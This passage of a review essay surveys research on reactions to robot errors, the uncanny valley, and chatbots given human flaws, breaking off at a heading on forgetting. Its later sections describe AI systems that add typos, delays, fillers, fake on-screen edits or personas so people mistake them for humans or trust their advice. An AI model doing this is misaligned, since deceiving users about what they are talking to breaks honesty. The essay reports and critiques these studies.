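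The researchers then recorded what people did during each error. Head movements were the most common reaction (1,279 in total), mostly to look at the robot, the experimenter or another group member. People smiled 314 times, grimaced 124 times and laughed aloud 98 times. They made few hand gestures. Giuliani and colleagues also noticed that people often stood still when an error began, which they attributed to stress, but they didn't count how often this happened.

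The average numbers of laughs and smiles per error situation were these:

| | Laughs | Smiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical failure | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Social norm violation | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| In a group | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Alone with the robot | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Experimenter visible | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Experimenter out of sight | 0.01 | 0.41 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and having company had an especially large effect on laughter. When the experimenter was out of sight, the figures work out to one laugh in 158 error situations, though people still smiled fairly often. People seem to laugh at a robot mainly for, or with, someone else.

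The task may explain some of this difference. The experimenter stayed out of sight throughout only one of the five studies, the one with the toy-building robot. People in that study worked alone on a hands-on task, whereas the bartender's customers often came in groups and had little to do but watch. The statistical tests also treated all 578 errors as separate cases, so a few people who laugh easily could have strongly influenced the results.

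### Errors compared with ordinary moments

Giuliani and colleagues coded only errors, so their figures can't show whether people smile more at a robot that fails than at one that works. A later, larger collection of videos allows that comparison. It comes from an experiment in which 50 people worked with a robot that made deliberate errors, reported in *Static and temporal differences in social signals between error-free and erroneous situations* (Cahya, Ramakrishnan and Giuliani, 2019). *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (Förster, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection as 1,200 videos with 600 error situations. Face-tracking software coded the videos.

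People made more facial expressions, head gestures and gaze shifts during errors than when the robot worked properly, and their expressions lasted longer. They also looked longer at the robot and the table, and less at the objects they were working with. Errors clearly got people's attention, but longer facial expressions don't necessarily mean people were happier.

In *Human's Social Signals during Error Situations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ramachandran (2020) describes coding the 600 errors again by hand. There were 200 each of social norm violations, execution errors and planning errors, and people reacted most to the planning errors. But the reactions differed a good deal from person to person. Software trained on them could recognise an error well if its training data included the same person's reactions to other errors. If one person laughs where another goes quiet, the average number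 of laughs is a poor measure of how either of them feels.

*Signal or 'Noise'* reports a similar comparison outside the laboratory, using a coffee robot that stood in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people used it without a researcher present. They smiled at 60% of its 43 errors and laughed at 35%. But they also smiled while nothing was going wrong in 62% of the 39 interactions, and laughed in 33%. Comparing these percentages understates the effect of errors, because an interaction lasted over five minutes on average, while the first reaction to an error lasted only about nine seconds.

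The researchers saw some other reactions only in response to errors. People grimaced at 21% of the errors, froze at 14% and physically helped the robot at 44%.

### Teenagers as robot operators

The observations most favourable to robot errors come from four high schools in the north-western United States. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, Björling, Thomas and colleagues (2020) had 62 teenagers take turns operating a robot, talking to it about stress, and watching. One robot, a box with a face on a tablet, spoke whatever the operator typed. The other was soft and crocheted, couldn't speak, and moved when the operator tilted a phone.

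The operators were beginners and made mistakes. One tried to make the robot say "Wow", but it said "Wow, wow, wow, wow". Others turned the phone too far, which made the crocheted robot spin all the way around. Björling and colleagues expected repeated errors to irritate the teenagers, but often the operator, the user and the onlookers all smiled and laughed. One boy said the crocheted robot seemed "a little bit real" because it was a little hard to control.

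Björling and colleagues conclude that imperfection creates connection, because mistakes are human and teenagers value authenticity. This may be true, but everyone knew that a classmate was operating the robot. The teenagers may have been laughing at a friend who had pressed a key too many times, which is closer to the original pratfall experiment than to a robot that fails by itself. The researchers also didn't report how many errors there were or how many failed to get a good reaction.

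The teenagers didn't find all of the robot's errors charming. Spinning around was harmless, but they disengaged in almost every case when it gave advice, perhaps because unwanted advice can suggest that nobody was listening. When an operator had the robot tell someone to study a bit more next time, the reply was "Thanks robot, I didn't really need advice".

### Who repairs the breakdown

*Helping or watching it happen* (2026) examines the work people usually have to do to put things right after a robot fails. It uses 26 short clips from a laboratory study in Sweden, in which 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot called Epi. Epi marked its squares with coloured balls. It had no sensors in its hands, so it sometimes failed to pick up a ball, moved its empty hand to the board and opened it as if placing one.

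Players dealt with this in different ways. One gently rolled the dropped ball along under Epi's moving hand to the square Epi was aiming for. Another treated the empty-handed gesture as a real move and blocked the line Epi would have made. A third kept looking at Epi but asked the researcher, "should I help him?" One woman leaned forward and back several times, apparently uncomfortable reaching so close to the robot, then pulled the ball out from under its hand.

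The researchers conclude that the burden of repair often falls on the human. They include emotional work in this, since some players looked sad for Epi or laughed awkwardly, as if to smooth over an embarrassing moment. If they are right, people smile at a robot's mistake partly for the benefit of the robot or the watching researcher.

The clips can't show how common any of this was, because the researchers picked the interesting ones. The players couldn't easily leave, since they were taking part in an experiment. A researcher behind a curtain also did some of the repairs. The coffee robot's customers were free to leave, but they still often stepped in to help. Some of them caused new errors because the robot couldn't recognise what they had done.

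People sometimes helped the robots for reasons other than fondness. The coffee robot's customers had ordered a drink and wanted to get it. The noughts and crosses players had less to gain, and some helped Epi place its ball even after the game was decided. Those players may have felt some sympathy for it or liked things to be in order.

### What a laugh shows

Giuliani and colleagues suspect that their participants smiled out of frustration, citing an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which 90% of people smiled while filling in a web form designed to frustrate them. Frustration may well explain some of the smiles, but people can be frustrated alone, so it doesn't explain why laughter nearly disappeared when the experimenter was out of sight.

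People who laugh at a robot's errors may be partly embarrassed. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people gave instructions to a "trainee robot" played by an actor in mirrored sunglasses. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately made errors with six of the twelve items of clothing. People laughed more at the errors, but they also apologised and wondered whether their instructions had been at fault. One said, "I'm sorry", laughed, asked for the item to come out of the wrong basket, and laughed again. The participants could see that the "robot" was a person, so they may have been more embarrassed than they would have been with a machine.

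Surprise can also make people laugh, particularly in a group. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a man who asked a robot for a joke and got no answer. Two bystanders made excuses for it, one saying it hadn't finished its dance. The robot then told the man to say so if he wanted it to stop dancing. Everyone laughed, and one bystander said the robot was trolling him. They were enjoying each other's company and the story they had built around the robot's silence as much as they were enjoying the robot.

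Observations of children with Aibo, a robot dog, support both amusement and company as explanations for their laughter. According to *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019), most of the children's laughter seemed to express amusement or joy. But about 54% of the turns in which they laughed weren't part of any interaction with the dog.

Förster and colleagues report a suggestion by the researcher Vladislav Maraev that machines should sometimes treat laughter as negative feedback. In his invented example, a customer orders a vegan bean burger, the system asks whether they want a vegan beef burger, and the customer laughs to mean no.

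In the library experiment in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, far more people laughed when the robot commented on its accidents, but they didn't rate it as any friendlier. This is the best evidence that laughing at a robot's error, which shows that the person noticed something odd, is different from liking the robot. It is also a reason to be more cautious about amusement as an explanation for the Salzburg result, since some of the laughter there may have been embarrassment.

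### When video and questionnaires disagree

In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used both methods with 59 children aged 8 to 10 in Portugal. A small robot called Simon told each child to ask it to fetch the researcher. When the child asked, it replied "Sorry I do not understand" up to three times before agreeing.

On video, the children were mostly confused after the first failure and frustrated by the third. Some looked around for the researcher or stopped talking to Simon. A few seemed amused, but no more at the third failure than at the first. Adults react similarly, according to *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), which describes 26 people going from confusion to pursed lips and impatient voices as a robot kept failing.

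Yet the children's ratings of Simon barely changed. Beforehand and afterwards, they rated its competence, trustworthiness and pleasantness, and how much they wanted to talk to it again and be its friend. None of the five ratings changed significantly. Judging by the questionnaire alone, the errors didn't seem to bother them. Perhaps they forgave Simon once it did as they asked, or perhaps they were being kind.

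Simon also interrupted about half of the children earlier in the session. Of the 25 whose reactions Parreira and colleagues could analyse, 21 simply answered the new question. Video can't show whether the children thought the interruption was rude, or even noticed it.

Politeness can also hide what people think of a robot. Förster and colleagues describe a test of a robot receptionist for hospitals, in which a student asked it for directions to the exit. The robot heard "Netflix" and replied, "Such a lot of waiting around isn't there." The student said thank you and left. Participants were more critical in their ratings, and they didn't feel that the robot had heard them correctly most of the time.

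Video shows how a reaction develops better than a rating given afterwards, which would combine the whole reaction into one number. When the coffee robot dropped a capsule on the floor, someone said "Oh no", and as it carried on, they worked out that it couldn't brew coffee without one. But people who are alone rarely explain their reactions. Groups said something informative about 96% of the coffee robot's errors, compared with 15% for people on their own.

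### After the novelty

The little evidence on repeated errors suggests that the laughter fades quickly. Barnard and colleagues found that reactions weakened within a single session. One person laughed, smiled and bent towards the "robot" at its first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. The researchers suggest that the weaker reaction could reflect acceptance or resignation.

Repeated failures made the coffee robot's customers less patient. The robot made more than one error in 13 interactions. In seven of these, people made negative remarks, and one person called the robot a little stupid. In six, people looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. In nine, somebody stepped in to help.

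Staff who work with such robots see many more errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* cites observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers often encountered errors daily and had to work out their own fixes. It also cites a four-week field study of a social robot in which people's reactions to breakdowns changed over time.

Neither of these shows whether people liked the robots more or less because of the errors. Delivery, shop and home robots can fail in front of the same people for months, but studies from 2025 and 2026 that track how much those people like them are hard to find. Biswas and Murray collected ratings over three meetings, but under controlled conditions and with robots whose mistakes came with jokes and conversation. Researchers could ask a public robot's regular users to rate it every week, but many may not respond. Few of the coffee robot's customers answered the survey they were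 emailed after each order.

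## Whether flawless behaviour is itself unsettling

People might like faulty robots partly because flawless ones unsettle them. The uncanny valley, the best-known theory about unsettling robots, supports this idea less than it seems to, because it concerns how robots look and move and attributes the eerie feeling to imperfections. Nobody appears to have measured whether a robot becomes creepier when it stops making mistakes.

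### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley in a 1970 essay. The authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), describes a graph of people's affinity for a thing against its human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the origin because it hardly looks human and people feel little for it. Affinity rises for toy robots with faces and limbs, drops below zero close to full human likeness, and then climbs to its highest point at a healthy person.

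Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley. Such a hand can have veins and fingerprints, so someone may think it is real until they shake it and find it cold and limp. Mori thought movement would exaggerate the whole curve, making a moving prosthetic hand eerier than a still one. He also described a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile looked happy at the right speed but creepy at half speed.

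In both examples, the eerie feeling comes from a flaw, since the hand is too cold and the smile is too slow. A perfect copy of a person would be past the uncanny valley. Mori's theory therefore doesn't imply that flawless behaviour is unsettling. It implies nearly the opposite for a very humanlike robot, because one badly timed movement could make the robot eerie.

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak of the uncanny valley curve, where a robot looks moderately human and people feel considerable affinity for it. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (2025), MacDorman interprets this to mean that only humanoid robots, not industrial robots or lifelike androids, can evoke affinity without the risk of seeming eerie. Mori based the curve on personal experience and conjecture, not on data.

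### What the pooled data show

Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) tested the curve in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* by combining 49 studies, which had 3,556 participants in total. Each study used the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likability, and showed people a real robot or a picture or video of one. Together, the studies contained 131 evaluations of robots, a third of them of NAO.

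A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, so the simplest equation that can describe it is a cubic one:

likability = b₀ + b₁A + b₂A² + b₃A³

Here A is the robot's average anthropomorphism score, and the researchers estimate the four b values from the data. Mara and colleagues found that a cubic curve fitted better than a simpler one. Likability rose with anthropomorphism, then levelled off at a score of about 4 out of 5. They found no dip. The curve explained only about 5% of the variation in likability between samples, so how much people liked a robot depended mostly on other things.

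The missing dip isn't evidence against Mori, because there is hardly any data in the part of the scale where it should be. The average anthropomorphism scores ran from 1.20 to 4.14, with a median of 2.61, and very few were above 3.5. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the valley. They also found no sign that movement exaggerates the curve, although only 19 evaluations were of robots that stayed still.

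Other evidence makes some kind of uncanny valley fairly likely. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 72 studies and found a significant effect overall. Ratajczyk analysed over 220,000 YouTube comments in a doctoral dissertation and found that more humanlike robots attracted more negative comments.

The NAO robot in the Salzburg experiment scored below the meta-analysis median for anthropomorphism, both with and without errors. In this part of the range, people generally like a robot more when it seems more human, so the errors can't have made the robot more likable by moving it away from Mori's uncanny valley. The flawless robot's likability score of 3.93 was almost identical to the meta-analysis median of 3.92, so its perfect behaviour doesn't seem to have put people off.

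### Machines that seem to feel

A machine's behaviour might fall into an uncanny valley, whatever the machine looks like. The best evidence concerns machines that seem to have feelings. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, distinguish experience, the capacity to feel and sense, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. They argue that a humanlike robot unnerves people because its face suggests that it can feel, which people don't expect of a machine.

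In one experiment, people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw its face, and others saw only the wiring at the back of its head and body. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and thought the robot was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

The other two experiments used written descriptions. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer, and in the other, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental abilities. Their average unease was as follows:

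| What people read about | Unease (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary but powerful computer | 1.22 |
| A computer that plans and has self-control | 1.36 |
| A computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| A man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

People were uneasy about a computer that could feel, but a computer that could plan made them hardly more uneasy than an ordinary one. This is evidence against the idea that a very capable machine is unsettling in itself. However, in online experiments reported in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that robots described as able to plan were eerier than robots described as tools, though less eerie than robots described as able to feel. A machine's capability may therefore cause some unease, especially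 if the machine is a robot, but the ability to feel causes more.

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 people watch characters in virtual reality have an empathetic conversation. The characters looked and behaved the same for everyone, but some people thought they were autonomous AIs and others thought humans were controlling them. Those who thought they were AIs found them eerier, although both groups found them equally humanlike and attractive. Stein and Ohler connect this to a threat to human distinctiveness, since people tend to think of empathy as something only humans have.

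Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, come closer to finding an uncanny valley in a machine's behaviour. They had 193 students talk to a scripted AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a person. The counsellor either said nothing about its own experiences, mentioned them lightly, or confided deep emotions. With the machinelike counsellor, students felt more intimacy when it disclosed a little than when it disclosed nothing or a lot. With the humanlike counsellor, ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. Students didn't judge the deep disclosures to be more inappropriate, so inappropriateness probably doesn't explain why intimacy fell when the machinelike counsellor disclosed a lot.

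However, a robot's appearance may matter more than any of this. Jang and colleagues cite a later analysis of many studies in which a robot's looks often had a stronger effect on how eerie it seemed than claims about its feelings did. When people could see the robot as well as read about it, the written claims had a negligible effect.

None of these machines unsettled people by being too good at a task. If the empathetic characters and the confiding counsellor were unsettling, it was because they seemed to have an inner life. A robot could carry out every instruction perfectly without giving that impression, and one that talked about its fear of the dark could give it despite making many mistakes.

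### Moral decisions by humanlike robots

Appearance can also affect how people judge a robot's decisions. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, gave people moral dilemmas in which someone had to choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A picture next to each dilemma showed the decision-maker as a man, Honda's clearly mechanical Asimo robot, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face.

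The first study had 150 participants at a public library in Finland, and the second had 398 online. In both, people judged identical decisions to be less moral when Sonny or iClooney made them than when the man or Asimo did, so they didn't seem to mind a robot making moral decisions as long as it looked like a robot. The average gap in the larger study was roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

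A larger follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), had mixed results. Its first study used full-body photographs of four real robots and a man, with 624 participants. When the decision was to sacrifice someone, people again judged the creepy robots more harshly. When the decision was to refuse, they judged the creepy robots more favourably than the others, which nobody had predicted. A second study with 221 people used computer-generated faces and found no effect of appearance.

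The pattern therefore depends on both the decision and the pictures. It is also weak evidence about flawless conduct, because every robot made the same choices and a dilemma has no flawless answer. It does suggest that two robots that behave identically could get different reactions because they look different, so a result from a small NAO robot may not apply to a lifelike android.

### Experiments that vary only perfection

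A direct test would use one robot, vary only how perfectly it behaves, and measure how unsettling people find it. No published experiment appears to have done all three. In the Salzburg experiment, Mirnig and colleagues did the first two but measured how much people liked the robot instead of how unsettling they found it.

In one of that experiment's LEGO tasks, the robot asked people to build a face showing how they felt. Most people in both groups built a happy one, and Mirnig and colleagues saw no apparent difference between the groups. Of those who had met the flawless robot, one felt puzzled and one felt silly, but none of the faces the researchers could interpret showed fear. People may have been reluctant to build a frightened face with a researcher in the room. Still, this is a hint that flawless behaviour isn't strongly unsettling, since some people would probably have built less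 cheerful faces if it were.

People also rated Polakow and colleagues' logical and fallacious robots about the same on perceived safety, the Godspeed scale that covers how anxious or relaxed people feel. But they couldn't consciously tell the two robots apart, so neither can have seemed noticeably more perfect.

Behaviour alone can change how human a robot seems. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes experiments in Italy and Singapore with iCub, a child-sized humanoid. After spending time with an iCub that behaved like a person, people were more likely to explain its actions by what it wanted or believed. An iCub that behaved like a machine had no such effect. The researchers didn't measure whether the robot disturbed people, and machinelike behaviour isn't the same as flawless behaviour.

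*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the closest test of whether a superior robot is threatening, a 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues. People watched a mock interview with a robot that looked either very human or not very human. A narrator said either that the robot had various mental and physical abilities or that it surpassed people in them. People saw the humanlike robot as a threat only if they were told it surpassed people, and didn't see the other robot as a threat in either case. Great ability seems to worry people when the robot looks human, and NAO doesn't.

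### Too distant or too human

There are two ways in which flawless behaviour could put people off, and they are easy to confuse because both predict that errors make a robot more likable. The distance account is Aronson's explanation applied to machines, in which a flawless robot seems remote and an error brings it closer to us. In the too-human account, a robot that gets everything right is disturbingly like a person, and an error is a comforting reminder that it's a machine. They disagree about almost everything else:

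| | Distance account | Too-human account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of errors on anthropomorphism | Higher | Lower |
| Errors that should help most | Ones people make, such as forgetting a name | Ones only machines make, such as repeating a word in a loop |
| Robots that should gain most | Ones that seem cold and superior | Ones that could almost pass for a person |

The idea that flawless robots are unsettling because they seem too human draws heavily on the Salzburg participant who said that a perfectly smooth interaction would be scary because it would be "too human-like". But the researcher asked about mistakes only when interviewing people who had met the faulty robot, so this participant was imagining a flawless robot, not describing one they had met.

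Press coverage made the remark sound like a finding. In *Researchers Find That a Flawless Robot Creeps People Out*, Robitzski joins it to another comment, "I do not like it less because of the mistakes", as if one person had said both in a single answer. Mirnig and colleagues list the two comments separately. They found that people liked the flawless robot slightly less than the faulty one, not that it creeped them out.

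The anthropomorphism ratings don't show which account is right. When the robot made errors, the ratings fell in Salzburg, as the too-human account predicts, and rose in Bielefeld, as the distance account predicts, but neither change was significant. At the University of Hertfordshire, people found a working robot more humanlike than a faulty one, which fits the too-human account, but they also trusted the working robot more, which doesn't. Liking rose by a similar amount in Salzburg and Bielefeld, so both accounts may be wrong about why people liked the robot more when it made errors.

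The too-human account also fits the Salzburg study poorly because nobody there seems to have found the robot very human. Even the flawless version was rated 2.33 out of 5, closer to the "fake" end of the scale. When the robot asked people at the start to define a robot, 17 used the word "machine" and 10 said "device". Four chose a word such as "creature" or "life form", but they all qualified it with a word such as "artificial" or "mechanical".

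Another possibility is that a flawless robot is threatening because it seems superior, whether or not it seems human. Errors would then help by making the robot look less able. Ragni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though people may just have enjoyed an easier game. The Salzburg results don't fit, because the robot's errors didn't make it seem less intelligent.

Many people seem to expect a robot to work perfectly, although all these explanations depend on people being uncomfortable with one that does. When the Salzburg robot asked which skills a robot should have, eight people said that it should work without errors or do what it was told. *Understandable Robots*, in which errors lowered people's opinion of a robot, suggests that participants had a perfectly functioning robot in mind and that researchers should try getting them used to mistakes first.

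If people expect robots to be perfect, a flawless one ought to be reassuring. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) makes a similar argument about looks. It interprets Mori's first peak as how people expect a typical robot to look, and proposes that designs close to it are the least eerie. Nobody has shown that this applies to behaviour. If it does, a robot that forgets people's names could seem eerier, because people probably don't expect a typical robot to do that.

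An android that people could briefly mistake for a person would allow a fairer test of the too-human account. One group would talk to it while it worked perfectly, and a second would hear it get stuck on a word. If the account is right, the second group should be relieved, but Mori's half-speed smile suggests that they would be horrified. A third group could hear the android call them by the wrong name. A person might make the same mistake, so it shouldn't reassure anyone that the android is a machine.

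### Disliking people who are too good

People can also be put off by moral perfection, which is different from never making mistakes. The contestant in the 1966 experiment was brilliant at quizzes, but nothing suggested he was especially virtuous.

In her 1982 essay *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf considers a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She argues that we should not want ourselves or our friends to live up to this ideal. Someone who spends every spare hour helping others has no time to read novels, play the oboe or get better at tennis. A moral saint would also have trouble enjoying a cynical or sarcastic joke, and Wolf suspects they would be dull company.

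Much of this argument doesn't apply to machines. A person who gives up the oboe to do good loses something valuable, but a robot that never plays it has given up nothing. The point about dullness applies better, at least to robots meant to be companions. Biswas and Murray's participants did prefer the robot that bragged and made excuses, but that robot also talked more. Wolf was also arguing about what makes a good life, not predicting whom people will like.

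In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Minson and Monin asked meat eaters how they felt about vegetarians. When participants wrote down whatever words came to mind, 47% included negative ones. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, people rated vegetarians less positively if they had first thought about how vegetarians judge meat eaters.

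These results suggest that people resent do-gooders because they feel judged by them. A robot that never drops a cup gives nobody a reason to feel judged, but one that refuses to help with a white lie or comments on its owner's dinner might, provided the owner believes it has an opinion of them or was built by someone who does. Nobody appears to have tried the vegetarian experiment with machines. If people did resent a preachy robot, there would be little reason to expect that making it clumsy would help, because a clumsy robot can be just as preachy.

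## Chatbots and synthetic voices given human flaws

The idea of building mistakes into a machine is older than the pratfall effect. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

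Turing's sample dialogue contains a mistake like this, though he doesn't mention it. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Someone who forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column would get the same wrong answer, so if Turing put the error there on purpose, he chose a very human one. He also thought a faulty machine would probably reveal itself by making an unsuitable kind of mistake.

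The mistakes in Turing's machine were meant to make it pass for a person, not to make people like it. A flaw could help a machine fool someone who doesn't know what they are talking to. The same flaw might not make the machine more likable, or even make it seem more humanlike to someone who knows it is a machine.

By the 1990s, programmers were building human flaws into chatbots. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), a chatbot called Julia imitated human typing with delays and a few errors. Philip Maymin entered a program in the 1995 Loebner contest, a Turing test competition, and slowed its typing so much that one judge had time for only one or two questions. This also gave the program less time to produce a foolish answer.

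In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings and said "um" and "mm-hmm" as it talked. Google's engineers said these sounds signaled that the system was still processing, and that people in their user studies found conversations more natural when the system used them. The signal was useful because silence on the phone can make people wonder whether the line has gone dead.

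### The 2025 Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each five-minute round, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI side by side and then chose which was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played in two versions. One had only basic instructions and some background information, and the other also had a persona to adopt. The older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines. Interrogators chose the AI over the real person this often:

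| | Without persona | With persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

If interrogators couldn't tell an AI from a person, they would judge the AI to be the human about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so it seemed more human than the real people did. The persona raised the rate at which interrogators chose GPT-4.5 by 37 percentage points and LLaMa by 18.

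The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old into video games and internet culture. The model was instructed to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use some slang, and keep most replies under five words. It was also told that it didn't have "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. None of the instructions called for factual errors. Apart from the punctuation, the persona mostly limited how much of its ability the model showed.

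Jones and Bergen didn't test these instructions separately, so it isn't clear how much the missing apostrophes contributed compared with the short replies or the personality. Artificial typing delays can't explain the gain, because the versions without the persona had them too.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators often cited linguistic style as their reason for deciding which conversation partner was human, with remarks such as "they had a typo". Their decisions were among the most accurate when they cited a lack of knowledge, presumably because the real people had gaps in what they knew, though a model can fake such gaps. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude, so a machine can seem human without being pleasant. Jones and Bergen didn't ask how much people liked their conversation partners.

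*Who are you?* (2026) notes that success in these tests depends strongly on the prompt. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while real people did so in 66%. Developers could also train a model to behave like a human without a special prompt. *HAL* (2026) describes a method that starts from the 2025 transcripts. An AI judge guessed which speaker was human and explained why, and the researchers condensed 2,735 of these explanations into a list of humanlike traits to use in training.

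### Typing errors

A program can add typing errors by changing letters in a finished reply at a chosen rate. For comparison, *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites a review of first-year college writing in the United States that found two or three mistakes per 100 words. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment in which people and AIs chatted in groups, the people made about twice as many spelling errors as the AIs, although one model came close to the human rate. A typo is therefore limited evidence that a person is typing.

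Typos can help a participant seem human in a Turing test. *Normality and the Turing Test* quotes a review by Warwick and Shah, who concluded that "the occasional spelling mistake seems to add human credibility". In one of the tests they reviewed, a judge correctly identified a person as human partly because of all the spelling mistakes.

*I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018) found that typos made a chatbot seem less human. A researcher ran the "chatbot", which answered a prepared set of questions. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) reports that most earlier studies also found that typing errors lowered perceived humanness and social presence, the feeling of being with someone.

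These results are compatible if people interpret a typo differently depending on what they think they are talking to. Someone who is unsure may take it as a sign that a person is typing, while someone who expects a machine may think it is badly made, since people know that computers can spell. This is only a guess, but it would mean that typos help a chatbot mainly when they mislead people about what it is.

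Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) argue in *Imperfectly Human* that errors in text conversations can make the sender seem more human, particularly if the sender corrects them. A correction shows that the sender noticed the mistake and cared enough to fix it.

People's attitudes to typos may also be changing because AI writes so much polished text. In *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026), Nicole Ellison, an expert in online communication at the University of Michigan, suggests that a typo may now show that the writer cared enough to write the message themselves. If so, a chatbot that adds typos would be exploiting a signal that works only while few machines add them.

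### Reply delays and visible corrections

Jones and Bergen's AIs waited before each reply for roughly this many seconds:

delay = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The second term simulates typing time and the third simulates reading time. The typing rate, reading rate and thinking time all varied slightly at random. A 30-character reply to a 40-character message would take 1 + 9 + 1.2 = 11.2 seconds, plus the thinking time.

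Zhou and Hu describe earlier experiments in which chatbots that waited before replying seemed more humanlike than those that replied almost instantly, even though people knew they were talking to a machine. In another experiment, people were more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice when its response times varied. This result is more worrying because varying the delay doesn't improve the advice.

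In their own experiment, Zhou and Hu had people chat about hobbies with three versions of a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. One typed quickly, one paused as it typed, and one both paused and edited its text on screen. To produce the edits, the program picked letters, words or sentences at random to delete, insert or change, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym. The chatbot was therefore acting out second thoughts that it didn't have. The average ratings, on five-point scales, were these:

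| | Fast | Pauses | Pauses and edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | 2.46 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Naturalness | 2.91 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Response time | 4.55 | 3.46 | 3.82 |

Of the 11 people whose data were complete enough to use, six preferred the version that edited itself, three the fast one and two the one that only paused. They also rated the editing version slightly higher than the fast one for competence and friendliness. But the sample was small, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

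The participants' comments are another reason for caution. Some said the pausing chatbot repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. The pauses can't have caused this, because all three versions used the same model. With so few people and at most five messages per conversation, one version may have had worse conversations by chance. One participant also found the editing version's imitation of a person somewhat "creepy".

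### Fillers, pauses and breaths

Synthetic voices can now hesitate, but many still hesitate less than people do. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They recorded 28 people talking with the systems, and 397 people then listened to short dialogues and judged whether one of the speakers was human. The systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time, while real people were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

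Raters scored the dialogues on 18 features of human speech. The systems came close to people on logic, pronunciation and memory within the conversation. They did much worse on how they sounded. Their rhythm was too regular, and they used few fillers such as "um", hedges such as "probably", or audible breaths. They were also too formal and too quick to agree, apologise and say thank you.

Li and colleagues didn't add fillers such as "um" to a system and play it to listeners again, so the experiment doesn't show that a voice needs more of them. Listeners may instead have recognized the systems by their flat emotion or constant agreement. The researchers also made the gaps between speakers similar and left out many human recordings with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed two of the flaws that make human conversation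 sound human. The listening data date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer voices may do better.

Listeners didn't rate how much they liked the voices either. In the most similar robot experiment, by Gompei and Umemuro, a NAO that made slips of the tongue seemed less sincere. A filler is milder than a slip because it isn't an error, but it could still make an answer sound uncertain. That would be useful when the answer is uncertain, but misleading otherwise.

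### Forgetting

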